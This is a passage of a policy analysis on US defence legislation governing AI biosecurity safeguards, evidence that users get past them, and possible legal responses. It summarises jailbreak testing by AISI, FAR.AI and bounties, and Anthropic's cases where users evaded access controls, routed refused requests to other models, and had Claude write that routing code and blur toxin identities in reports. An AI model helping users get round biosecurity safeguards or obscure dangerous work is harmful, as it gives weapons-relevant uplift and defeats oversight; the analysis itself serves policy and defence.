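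The word "obtain" extends the rule to free models. If the Secretary designated an open-weight design tool, an army laboratory could not simply download it. The university that built the tool would have no contract with the department and no reason to fill in its forms, so the department would probably have to do the testing itself.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, summarises the section in *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026) as a ban on buying AI models that are inconsistent with the framework. This summary is fair but makes the rule sound broader than it is.

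The rule covers nothing until the Secretary makes a designation. The risk must also be one "to the Department of Defense", an odd limit for a danger that would mostly affect civilians. A Secretary could easily justify designating a model, since a pandemic would reach military bases, but a reluctant one could use the wording as an excuse not to.

The Secretary could also waive the rule for a particular purchase because of urgent circumstances or overriding national security needs. A waiver would have to be in writing, last for a limited time and describe other controls that reduce the risk. The congressional defence committees would receive it within 30 days. These conditions are sensible, but no one outside the department would have to approve the waiver.

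The Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue guidance, and the ban would begin 18 months after the guidance came out, so late guidance would postpone the ban. If the bill became law in late December 2026 and the guidance came out on time, the ban would start in late December 2028, about a month before the next president took office. That two-year delay is six times the four-month lag that Epoch estimated between the best closed and open models.

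### Whether the public would benefit

A company that sells one model to both the Pentagon and the public might add a safeguard for the Pentagon and keep it in the public version. This is most likely for trained refusals, which are part of the model, because maintaining two versions costs money. It is less likely for a classifier, which the host can run on the military service and leave off the public one.

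The military version might refuse fewer requests. Scientists who work on defences against biological weapons need answers that no company would give to an anonymous user, and section 1654 requires the Secretary to tailor the requirements to the technology and how the department uses it. For a group of vetted researchers, strict access checks and good records may protect better than refusals do, but the public gains nothing from safeguards of that kind.

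The more useful by-product may be information, since the department could ask contractors for summaries of their biosecurity tests, including what the testers managed to extract and how the company responded. Some of those findings would apply equally to the public product. However, the section only requires the Secretary to report on the programme to the congressional defence committees, first within 180 days and then yearly for three years. It does not require the department to pass the findings to the Commerce Department or a state attorney general.

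Section 1652 of the U.S. Senate bill would also require contractors whose goods or services use AI to give the department a detailed inventory before it signed, renewed or extended a contract. The inventory would list the system's classifiers, filters and training data, including where the data came from. The list does not mention biology, but an official could use the inventory to check whether a model had been trained on sensitive pathogen data. Because the inventory would also help an attacker, the bill calls for guidance on storing it securely.

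### The House bill and the final text

It is unclear whether the bill that the House passed on 22 July contains anything like section 1654. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee has sections on reporting AI incidents and weaknesses, deploying AI models rapidly, and making biological products near the front line. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the incident programme would find and fix problems with AI across the department. The deployment framework would speed up security approval and the addition of models to the department's AI platforms. Neither measure is aimed at biological weapons, though a model that gave a soldier dangerous biological advice might count as an incident.

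The House's interest in speed could conflict with the Senate committee's testing rule. The Senate text has some of the same tension. Section 1646 would expand the number and variety of models on GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, and lower the barriers for small suppliers, but biosecurity testing might be one of the higher barriers they face. However, section 1654 allows tiered requirements, so the Secretary could exempt a translation tool by not designating it and concentrate on models with real biological ability.

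In early December the negotiators were still working on the final text, so section 1654 could become law, change or disappear. NSCEB lists it under the committee chairman's language, which suggests it had the Republican majority's support from the start.

### Reports from AI contractors

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced a separate defence bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), in the U.S. Senate on 2 June. Section 4 would put human decision-makers in charge of military AI, but the next section bears more directly on biology. The bill would write a reporting duty into the department's AI contracts. Section 1634 of the Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar duty through regulations.

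| | Section 1634, defence bill | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | At least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, held or sought, and either $1 billion in AI research and development over three years or use of a model from a developer that spent that much | Any company that develops or provides a designated frontier model under a Pentagon contract |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Not named | Named |
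| Deadline | 72 hours for an acute national security risk | 72 hours for theft, foreign intrusion and tampering; 7 days for exploitable weaknesses and worrying model behaviour |

S. 4656 and section 1634 both require reports of "materially concerning model behavior", and both give evasion of safeguards and deception as examples. S. 4656 also lists "capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons", which section 1634 omits. A new biological capability might still fall under section 1634's general language on national security, and a contractor would have to report misuse risks that the Secretary specified. But the omission lets a company argue that it did not need to report a biological finding.

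"Evasion of safeguards" most naturally describes a model that gets around its own restrictions, rather than a user who circumvents them, because it appears in a list of things that a model does. A jailbreak fits better under another item in both texts, which covers newly found weaknesses, such as a "failure of access controls", that would let someone misuse a model.

On that reading, these measures would apply when a user gets past a classifier but loses the account before anyone is hurt, a case that SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do not clearly cover. Under S. 4656, a company that supplied a frontier model to the Pentagon would have seven days to report the weakness in the classifier, if a reasonable person would consider it material. The duty extends to any model the contractor develops or hosts, so it would apply even if the user had been on the public chatbot.

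Section 1634 could also require a report of the same incident, and sooner, but only if the incident presented an "acute national security risk". The Secretary would have to set out in regulations how serious a risk must be to qualify. A company with no defence contract would not have to report anything under either text, even if its model had given the same answers.

The reports might also go to people who could do little with them. Both measures name government recipients, including the contracting officer, the department's chief information officer, an AI security centre at the National Security Agency, and Cyber Command. These are good recipients for a report about a stolen model, but none of them specialises in disease. The Secretary could add other agencies, and a report on biological misuse would be far more useful if it also reached the people responsible for biodefence and public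 health.

A later Senate bill, S. 5601, also applies to contracts worth at least $100 million and requires notice within 72 hours. Like S. 4656, it will expire in January unless Congress enacts it. Section 1634 has a better chance of becoming law because it is already in the committee's defence bill.

### The amendments of June 2026

In June, House members offered three amendments that mentioned biological weapons. None had become law by early December, and it is unclear whether any is in the bill the House passed.

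Bob Latta's amendment would let companies share information about AI security risks and act on it together without breaking antitrust law. Otherwise, if competitors jointly postponed their new models, a regulator might suspect them of protecting their profits.

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed a similar amendment in the Senate on 13 July, with the same "substantially facilitate" wording on weapons. Under the exemption in its text (Congressional Record, 2026), companies could exchange information or help in good faith if their only purpose was to deal with a covered risk. They could also coordinate to delay or limit a model's release, but would first have to notify the attorney general in writing of the specific risk and the proposed restriction.

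If researchers found a universal jailbreak that defeated the biological safeguards of three competing models, the companies could tell one another about it and test fixes together. They could also agree to delay their next releases by a month, once they had sent the notice. The jailbreak should qualify if it created a substantial risk of helping with a biological weapon, because the amendment's definition of unauthorised access includes unauthorised use.

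A company behind its competitors would also have commercial reasons to welcome a shared delay, so the amendment limits the exemptions. A company relying on the exemption in court would have to prove its good faith, the exemption for sharing information would not permit price-fixing, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop an unreasonably anticompetitive arrangement. These limits might lead cautious lawyers to advise against a joint delay even when the danger was real. The clause on court orders also needs redrafting because it refers to a "section 3" that the amendment does not have, which suggests that someone adapted it from a free-standing bill.

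The exemption would let companies cooperate but not require them to, so its effect depends on whether they want to take part. It still has some value, because one company's discovery of a circumvention method can protect the users of every similar model. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which meant it was available for a vote but had not received one. Democrats then blocked the whole bill, and the committee text that negotiators started from does not include the amendment.

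Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed a bar on AI that enables the autonomous release of biological weapons. Most of the debate about uplift is instead about AI that helps someone make such a weapon. The bar would not apply if a chatbot taught a person to grow a pathogen and that person released it by hand. It would have little practical effect on American forces, because the United States has already renounced biological weapons and is a party to the treaty that bans them. It might have more value as a statement of principle that other countries could copy.

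The third amendment, from Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, called for yearly assessments of how adversaries use generative AI, including for biological weapons. The U.S. Senate text includes a comparable yearly report on what advanced AI chips contribute to China's military. Such a report imposes obligations only on the officials who write it. But Congress has little public evidence about hostile governments' use of AI in biology, and nearly all the uplift research concerns novices. A good assessment could show whether that focus on novices is right, although the most important findings would probably be classified.

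### How far purchasing power reaches

A government can make its terms a condition of a contract without first passing a law that binds the whole industry. CSET notes that the US federal government often uses its purchasing power to enforce policies among its suppliers. In support of section 1513, Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that procurement requirements give vendors a commercial reason to build in security from the start.

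The incentive depends on how much the seller wants the contract. For the hypothetical laboratory with $20 billion in annual revenue, a one-year contract worth $100 million would bring in only 0.5 per cent of that total. It could refuse the contract, although it would also give up future military work and some prestige. A specialist defence firm with few other customers would have to accept almost any terms.

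Section 1634's procurement rules set no fine, but the government may be able to enforce them through the False Claims Act. The rules would require contractors to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete. Under the Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly lies to it to obtain payment.

These sections have limited reach over the other invented developers. The start-up, with $30 million in revenue, is unlikely to hold $100 million in defence contracts, so section 1634 would probably not apply to it. Section 1654 would apply if the Pentagon wanted its model and the Secretary designated it. The university's design tool would come under section 1654 only if someone in the department tried to use it.

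The foreign open-weight developer has spent more than $1 billion on AI, so a large defence contractor that built a product on its model would have duties under section 1634. The Secretary could tell the contractor to get information from the developer, but the developer would be free to ignore the request, and its model would stay online for everyone else.

Section 1651 of the Senate committee's bill would tighten the fiscal 2026 act's restrictions on the Defense Department's use of certain AI. It names ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, and also covers any model derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or similar means. This would keep Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 off military systems, but a person at home could still download it, change its refusals and ask it anything.

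The main weakness of procurement as a biosecurity measure is that it directly covers only the Pentagon's own users. They are employed, identity-checked and bound by security rules, so they are among the users least likely to build a weapon unnoticed. Someone planning an attack would more likely choose a public service or an open model, which a purchasing rule affects only if the supplier decides to use the same safeguards everywhere.

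### The defence bill as a vehicle

Sponsors add their proposals to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) mainly because it has a record of passing. The Senate Armed Services Committee calls the fiscal 2027 bill the 66th in the series. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the NDAA as one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. The fiscal 2026 act created a committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on the evaluation and risks of advanced AI.

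A yearly bill also lets Congress correct earlier provisions. The fiscal 2026 section on restricted AI required the department to "consider issuing" guidance, and section 1651 would change this to "issue". If Congress enacted section 1654 and the Secretary designated no models, the next defence bill could name some. The drawback of legislating this way is that many provisions are temporary. The team that assesses models under section 1533 will cease to exist by 2030 unless Congress renews it.

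Although the defence authorization act always passes, it doesn't include everything its supporters want. Republican leaders, with Trump's support, tried to use the fiscal 2026 act to override state AI laws. MeriTalk reports that the proposal met strong resistance from both parties, and negotiators left it out of a compromise text of more than 3,000 pages. A broad duty on AI companies to maintain biological safeguards could also be left out, particularly if it reopened the dispute over preempting state laws.

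Committee jurisdiction is a less visible obstacle. The armed services committees oversee the Defense Department and its purchases. Consumer services and competition law belong to other committees, whose leaders tend to object when a defence bill covers their subjects. For example, the FRONTIER Act is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and an antitrust exemption would normally go to the judiciary committees. Section 1654 avoids this problem because it is a purchasing rule, which probably helps explain why it was written as one.

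The bill's military purpose also affects how it treats biology. NSCEB's statement on the Senate text is mostly about how biotechnology can serve the armed forces, such as by supplying, feeding and healing them. Besides section 1654, the statement lists section 882, which would restrict defence contractors from sharing sensitive information on synthetic biology with foreign entities of concern. Both sections are useful to a department concerned about foreign rivals and its own supply chain, but neither would apply to an American with no link to the armed forces who bought DNA from one company and asked another company's chatbot what to do with it.

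Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate committee from January, could put section 1654 into the fiscal 2028 bill if the negotiators drop it this month. He could also try to extend the testing rule to everything a defence contractor sells, including its public chatbot. That would protect many more people, but it would take the committee well beyond military purchasing. Pentagon suppliers would also have good reason to complain that competitors without defence contracts were exempt.

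## Evidence that users get past biosecurity safeguards

Section 1654 would require testers to find out whether people can get harmful help from a model despite its safeguards. Government testers and private researchers have already tested commercial models this way, and in September 2026 Anthropic published an account of users it had caught. The results are easy to misread, partly because "circumvention" can mean at least four things, and a safeguard that stops one may not stop the others.

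### Four kinds of circumvention

The most familiar kind of circumvention is getting the model to answer a request it should have refused, usually with a jailbreak. This gets past the model's trained refusals, and also the classifier if the company runs one. Access checks don't prevent it when the user is a paying customer under their own name, though monitoring may still catch them afterwards.

Users can also get around a company's access checks, for example by using a model from a country the company does not serve or by returning after a ban. They still face the same refusals and classifiers as everyone else, and may only want help with something harmless, such as statistics.

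Hiding the purpose of a request is harder to identify. The refusals and the classifier may work as designed, but they lack information about what the request is for. Often the request contains nothing false, as when a scientist describes the biology accurately but leaves out a military sponsor. Monitoring has the best chance of catching this, because a reviewer can look at weeks of use and at who the user seems to be.

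If one model refuses a user, they can also switch to a less guarded one, such as an open-weight model. In that case the first company's safeguards have all worked, and only a safeguard on the second model, not better ones on the first, would affect this user.

Official summaries tend to merge biosecurity safeguards with general access restrictions. The Congressional Research Service told Congress in November that users had "circumvented built-in biosafety- and biosecurity-related safeguards" at Anthropic, including the company's regional restrictions. But regional restrictions apply to any use of Claude, so a scientist in an excluded country would violate them even by asking it to proofread a letter.

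### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from dating scams to missile software. Five of its cases concern biology, and the dated ones are from May 2026. Anthropic says the users in all five got around the controls that block access to its models from certain regions.

| Research | Claude model | What the biological classifier did | Help that Claude gave |
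|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Not stated | Blocked the requests about a grant application; later editing went ahead | None with the application; editing of later research documents |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off stronger models | Planning, data analysis and writing, which Anthropic rates as limited uplift |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Opus 5 | Did not block it | A full grant application in about an hour |
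| Venom molecules | Not stated | Mostly did not intervene | A catalogue of molecules and software to design new ones |
| Redesign of toxins by computer | Not stated | Mostly did not intervene | Several research projects and their progress reports |

The chikungunya case began when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work was gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but a military institute was to do the work, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform's operator saw these scientists as customers annoyed by Claude's refusals, and built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model.

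Anthropic banned the accounts in May, worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the traffic, and told the other affected AI companies and the authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform from new subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through other companies. Claude wrote much of the code that steered biology questions away from it, because the operator had described the job in harmless terms. It also helped edit documents from the chikungunya research, whose wording by then made the work sound less worrying. In this one case, the classifier worked, but the access check failed twice, and the users hid their purpose and moved to another model.

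The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's newer models have classifiers that block this subject, so the researcher used only models from its weakest class. The company describes the help as "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". Few scientists would call designing a study clerical, but Anthropic is probably right that these models gave much less help than its best ones could have, since they can't do biological research at an expert's level.

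The orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller's account. More than a dozen unrelated customers used the account to send tens of thousands of messages within days. Claude gave one of these customers the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the classifier let the work through. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to keep or strengthen the virus's defences.

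The classifier, by design, did not block the researchers in the venom and toxin cases. Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were experts working on new molecules, mostly for medical purposes. One of them told Claude to keep the identity of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in quarterly reports to a national research programme. This concealed the work from the reports' readers, but Anthropic learned of it through the researcher's use of Claude.

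In the five accounts, the control on who could use the models failed, and so did the classifier's coverage. None of the accounts describes a jailbreak that got past the classifier on a subject it was meant to block. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* can give a different impression, because it opens by saying that the company "blocked" the scientists. In most of the cases, Claude did much of the work before anyone lost an account.

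Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Some had notable dual-use potential, but most were "ordinary civilian science".

### How much weight the cases can bear

Nobody outside Anthropic can check most of this. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, saying that naming them could put the scientists at risk. It also chose the cases in the report as the most notable and novel it had seen, so they are weak evidence of what typical misuse looks like. Anthropic also has something to gain from the account, because it sells the models whose classifiers come out well and concludes that the most advanced biological abilities belong in "trusted user programs" for customers it has vetted. The most believable parts are the admissions that a banned operator was back within days and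 that Claude had helped build the fallback, since a company writing purely for effect would probably have left them out.

The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It describes its findings as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern evade its controls, and says the findings are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

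Outside experts disagree about how worrying the research was. Wain-Hobson collects several reactions in *Anthropic Park 2*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now. The virologist Kristian Andersen called the work just basic research. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, said that nobody could tell from the report whether the work was connected to a weapons programme. He would want to know about the researchers' publications, their institution and its funding. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, had seen no example that would have been impossible without AI, though he thought AI put such protocols within reach of more people.

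Wain-Hobson replies that all five sets of users tried to hide who they were, which conscientious researchers do not do. But anyone in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide their location to use Claude at all, so many people with routine projects will have done it too, and the 30-day search found mostly routine projects. The request to keep a toxin's identity vague is stronger evidence of bad intent, because no regional restriction explains it, although it could have an innocent reason, such as worry about a rival laboratory or a nervous funder.

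### What testers have found

Controlled tests avoid the question of intent because everyone knows the testers are trying to break the safeguard. The fullest published results come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined.

AISI also found that jailbreaking was getting harder, at least in some cases. It compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, and measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The newer system took about 40 times as long, a rise from minutes to several hours according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

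That comparison covers only two systems, so it doesn't establish an industry trend. AISI stresses that safeguards vary a lot between models. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute thinks the difference usually depends on how much effort and money a company has put in.

An ordinary user would presumably need more hours than AISI's experts did. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and access to its safety monitors' reasoning, none of which an outsider has. OpenAI also switched off some protections and account enforcement during the tests, so the experts could keep trying when a real user might have been banned. AISI's figure is therefore more useful for comparing two models than for predicting how long a particular attacker would take.

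In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, the hours an expert needs to find one will become a less useful measure of how strong safeguards are, and the money needed may be a better one.

The security research non-profit FAR.AI measured cost in this way in July 2026 (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It ran 1,500 attacks, all built from publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. The attacks covered biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field.

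| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The zero success rates are encouraging but limited evidence. A thousand of the attacks on each model were random combinations, and a thousand failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. FAR.AI also used only known techniques, and describes its test as a floor. A model that resists those techniques could still be vulnerable to new ones, which AISI's experts look for. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this claim is about jailbreaks in general, and OpenAI does not give a separate figure for biology.

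Researchers at Cisco had an easier time, getting potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in short conversations, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no model is completely safe from a persistent enough user. These results may be consistent with FAR.AI's, since getting one bad answer is much easier than finding a method that works on most questions in a field, and a company may offer several models with safeguards of different strength.

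A test result can also go out of date while a model is still on sale. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November, using 542 biology questions that ranged from harmless to potentially catastrophic. Most models behaved much the same throughout. But one Anthropic model answered about 37% of the harmless questions at first and about 57% in early November, probably because somebody had adjusted a safeguard. An adjustment can also make a model answer fewer questions, and a test done at launch would miss either change.

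### OpenAI's bounty

OpenAI pays outsiders to look for failures of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one universal jailbreak that would get GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and offered $25,000 to the first person to get them all answered from a fresh conversation without triggering the moderation system. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the competition a permanent private programme. The programme has covered GPT-5.6 since late July and will move on to later models. Partial successes can earn smaller sums.

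OpenAI does not appear to have published a result from any of these rounds. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which for GPT-5.5 covers every prompt, answer and finding. This secrecy is reasonable because publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous, but it means outsiders can't tell whether a prize went unclaimed or was paid in private. The doubled reward doesn't show which happened either, since OpenAI may have raised it because nobody was winning or because the first winners had shown how much there was to find.

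Without revealing any method, OpenAI could say how many people entered, how many succeeded in part or in full, and how long the fixes took. The bounty probably helps OpenAI, but without these figures it gives legislators no evidence on whether the safeguards work.

### What nobody has counted

A successful test proves that a safeguard can fail, but not that anyone other than the tester has made it fail, or that the answers would have been of much use. AISI and FAR.AI both score a model on whether it complies, which is only the first step towards biological uplift. The novices in Active Site's trial had no safety classifiers to get past, which put them in much the same position as users with a working jailbreak, and AI still gave them no clear advantage on the core tasks.

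Cases of users being caught show that some people try to get past the safeguards and sometimes succeed. According to Digital Trends, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model in the summer of 2025. Specialists who later read some of the conversations judged parts of the answers dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned accounts. Some of the people asking were surely novelists, students or simply curious.

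Evidence of harmful intent is clearer outside biology. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Cambridge described in July how Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including for work on explosive devices.

Neither kind of evidence measures how often users get past safeguards without being caught. The number of users caught depends on how many people try and on how good the monitoring is. If a company bans 100 people for biological misuse, there were 200 offenders if its monitoring catches half of them, or 10,000 if it catches one in a hundred. The company cannot tell which from the number of bans. If that number rises to 150 the next year, it also cannot tell whether misuse has grown or monitoring has improved.

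A company might be able to estimate how many offenders it misses with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose an automated system flags 40 accounts, a separate team of investigators finds 30, and 12 accounts are on both lists. The investigators found 12 of the system's 40, or 30%. If the two searches are independent, the investigators probably found about 30% of all offenders too, which makes roughly 100 in total. The company has caught 58 of them and missed about 42. In practice, careless users are likely to turn up on both lists and careful ones on neither, so the true total would be higher. An auditor could also open covert test accounts and see how many the company caught, though the result would apply only to users who behave as the auditor did.

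Anthropic gives no such estimate for its biology cases. Its 30-day search covered activity it had already linked to certain institutions, so the results don't show how common such activity is among all users. The cases also come from only one company, and Anthropic says it knows of no other private company that has published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. SB 53 does not clearly require developers to report near misses, so another company with the same five cases could lawfully have chosen not to disclose them.

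The evidence also comes from an unusual sample of people. The testers are experts in breaking safeguards, and Anthropic's scientists are experts in biology. Almost no one in either group is a novice who wants to cause mass harm, the kind of person most uplift research is about. That may be because such people are rare, incompetent, or using tools that nobody monitors.

### Are safeguards useless?

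AISI has jailbroken every system it has tested, and one banned operator was active again within days. These failures show that safeguards cannot guarantee that users will be stopped, but they do not show that safeguards are useless.

The best evidence that the classifiers were not easy to get past is the trouble that people in Anthropic's cases took to avoid them. The platform's operator spent time and money on a fallback because Claude kept refusing the customers' questions. The bird flu researcher put up with old, weak models for weeks.

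Safeguards also work better together than alone. If each failed attempt at a jailbreak carried a 5% chance that monitoring would close the account, a person who needed one attempt would probably keep the account, while a person who needed 40 would have about an 87% chance of losing it. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters that jailbreaks have become slower to find, even if an expert always finds one eventually. The effect is much smaller if the user can open a new account in an afternoon, and it disappears for an open-weight model running on the user's own computer.

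RAND has warned that no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to develop a weapon with AI, and recommends several layers of safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Some of these layers are separate from the AI model, such as controls on the materials needed to make a weapon.

### Do they push users to weaker models?

The more favourable view is that safeguards make misuse harder and leave determined users with inferior tools. Anthropic argues this from the bird flu case, and it seems right about that case. AISI's 40-fold increase supports the claim that safeguards make misuse harder.

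Almost anyone who could afford a laboratory could also afford to spend $58 or $278 finding a jailbreak. A cost of more than $14,200 might stop an individual, but a state institute could easily afford it. A novice may also lack the skill to run such a search, whatever the budget, so strong safeguards probably hinder novices most.

The claim about weaker models has less support. The two models whose safeguards FAR.AI got past easily were leading commercial models, so a person whom Claude Fable 5 refuses need not use a model two years behind to get an answer. The chikungunya platform sent its refused questions to a competitor's model, which Anthropic describes as more permissive, not as less capable. It is safer to say that refused users can turn to less guarded models. Those models will sometimes also be weaker, but only if the companies with the strongest models all have good safeguards. One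 such company with poor safeguards would be enough to undo much of the benefit. Open-weight biological tools may have no lasting safeguard of this kind. AISI reported in October that leaving dangerous data out of a protein model's training is effective, but that users may be able to reverse it with fine-tuning.

Safeguards also do not push users to other models on subjects the safeguards do not cover. The orthopoxvirus application involved Opus 5, a far stronger model than the two the bird flu researcher used. Anthropic could widen its classifier to cover such work, and it has restricted a much broader range of dual-use questions on Claude Fable 5, though this also blocks some research. None of Anthropic's biology cases involved Fable or the even more capable Mythos models. That may be because the stricter safeguards worked, or because the users who got past them have not been caught yet.

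Anthropic prefers to offer the strongest biological abilities only to customers whose identity and institution it has checked, and to keep enough data to notice misuse. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also run trusted-access programmes. But such programmes rely on knowing who the customer is, which was the control that failed in all five of Anthropic's cases. A vetted programme would require much more from applicants than an ordinary subscription does, so it should be harder to enter under a false name. The provider would still need a way to notice when a dozen unvetted people were using one approved account.

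## How the law can respond to circumvention

Suppose a customer buys access to an AI model from a reseller under a false name, gets past the biological classifier, and receives several weeks of detailed help with a pathogen. The customer orders no materials and harms nobody. A legislature could hold the customer responsible, the developer whose safeguard failed, or the reseller that did not check the customer's identity. Under current US law, quite possibly none of them has done anything punishable.

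### What the law already forbids users to do

Section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". The section also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies to do so, and knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation to do so. The maximum penalty is life in prison. Someone who used a chatbot to help grow a pathogen for an attack would be guilty whether or not they had evaded a safeguard, and their chat history could help prove what they intended.

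The customer in the example has no pathogen. A prosecutor could try to charge an attempt, but courts generally require both the intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, and asking questions is rarely enough.

Congress has relaxed the intent requirement before. In October 2001 it added a lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years in prison, for possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors do not have to prove a plan to attack anyone. But this offence also requires a physical item, so it does not cover a person who has only information.

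Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the US Code forbids people to teach others how to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, including a biological one, or to distribute information on the subject, if they intend it to be used for a federal crime of violence or know that the recipient intends to use it that way. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) gives the maximum penalty as 20 years in prison, with fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation.

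This law punishes teaching, so someone who questions a chatbot would break it only by passing the answers on with the required intent or knowledge. The statute also covers companies, so a developer could in principle break it, but a developer rarely knows what any one user intends. It might break the law if its reviewers concluded that a customer was planning an attack and it kept the account open anyway.

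The main federal law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter files or other areas that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who types a jailbreak into a chat window is using a part of the service open to them, so the Act probably does not apply. It may apply to a user who returns after a ban. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that a company had broken the Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop.

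| What the user does | Section 175 | Section 842(p) | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the answers to grow a pathogen for an attack | Applies | Applies only if the user also teaches others | Probably does not apply |
| Gives the answers to someone they know is planning an attack | Applies if they help an organisation or act as an accomplice | Applies | Probably does not apply |
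| Returns under a false name after a ban, for harmless work | Does not apply | Does not apply | May apply |
| Gets past a classifier and keeps the answers, with no provable purpose | Does not apply | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |

So computer misuse law may fit a banned scientist who wants a letter proofread better than a novice who wants help with a pathogen.

It is hard for the law to deal with a user whose purpose can't be proved, because a novelist, a student, an annoyed virologist and a patient attacker can all behave the same way. Even after Anthropic described its five cases in some detail, experts could not agree whether the research was sinister. A company can close such a user's account, and perhaps sue for breach of contract, but the user may return within days. If Congress wanted to punish such a user, it would have to punish the evasion itself, which the government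 can prove from a company's records.

### Copyright law as a model

Copyright law has had an offence of circumvention since 1998. Section 1201 of title 17, which appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, even if they never copy anything illegally. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, defends this rule in *Anti-Circumvention of Technological Protection Measures*, arguing that circumvention can do the same kind of harm as infringement and lead to more infringement. The argument applies fairly well to biology, where prosecutors who wait for proof of a weapon may not act until after an attack.

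Section 1201 would rarely cover a jailbreak, because it protects copyrighted works and a chatbot's answer about a virus is probably not one. Congress would need a new offence, and the most useful part of Section 1201 to borrow may be its ban on tools. That ban covers trafficking in a product or service if its main purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller knowingly markets it for circumvention. A website that sold biological jailbreaks by subscription would meet all three tests. A general service for hiding one's location would probably meet none, even though some customers use it to get around regional restrictions. One seller can supply thousands of users and has to advertise to find customers, so a ban on selling tools would be easier to enforce than a ban on using them.

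The comparison with copyright works less well for the act of circumvention. A buyer without the key knows whether a DVD is locked, but a model's refusals are much less predictable. In SecureBio's repeated tests, one model still failed to answer about 43% of harmless biology questions in early November. A biologist might reasonably reword such a question until the model answers. If rewording counted as circumvention, honest researchers would regularly commit the offence.

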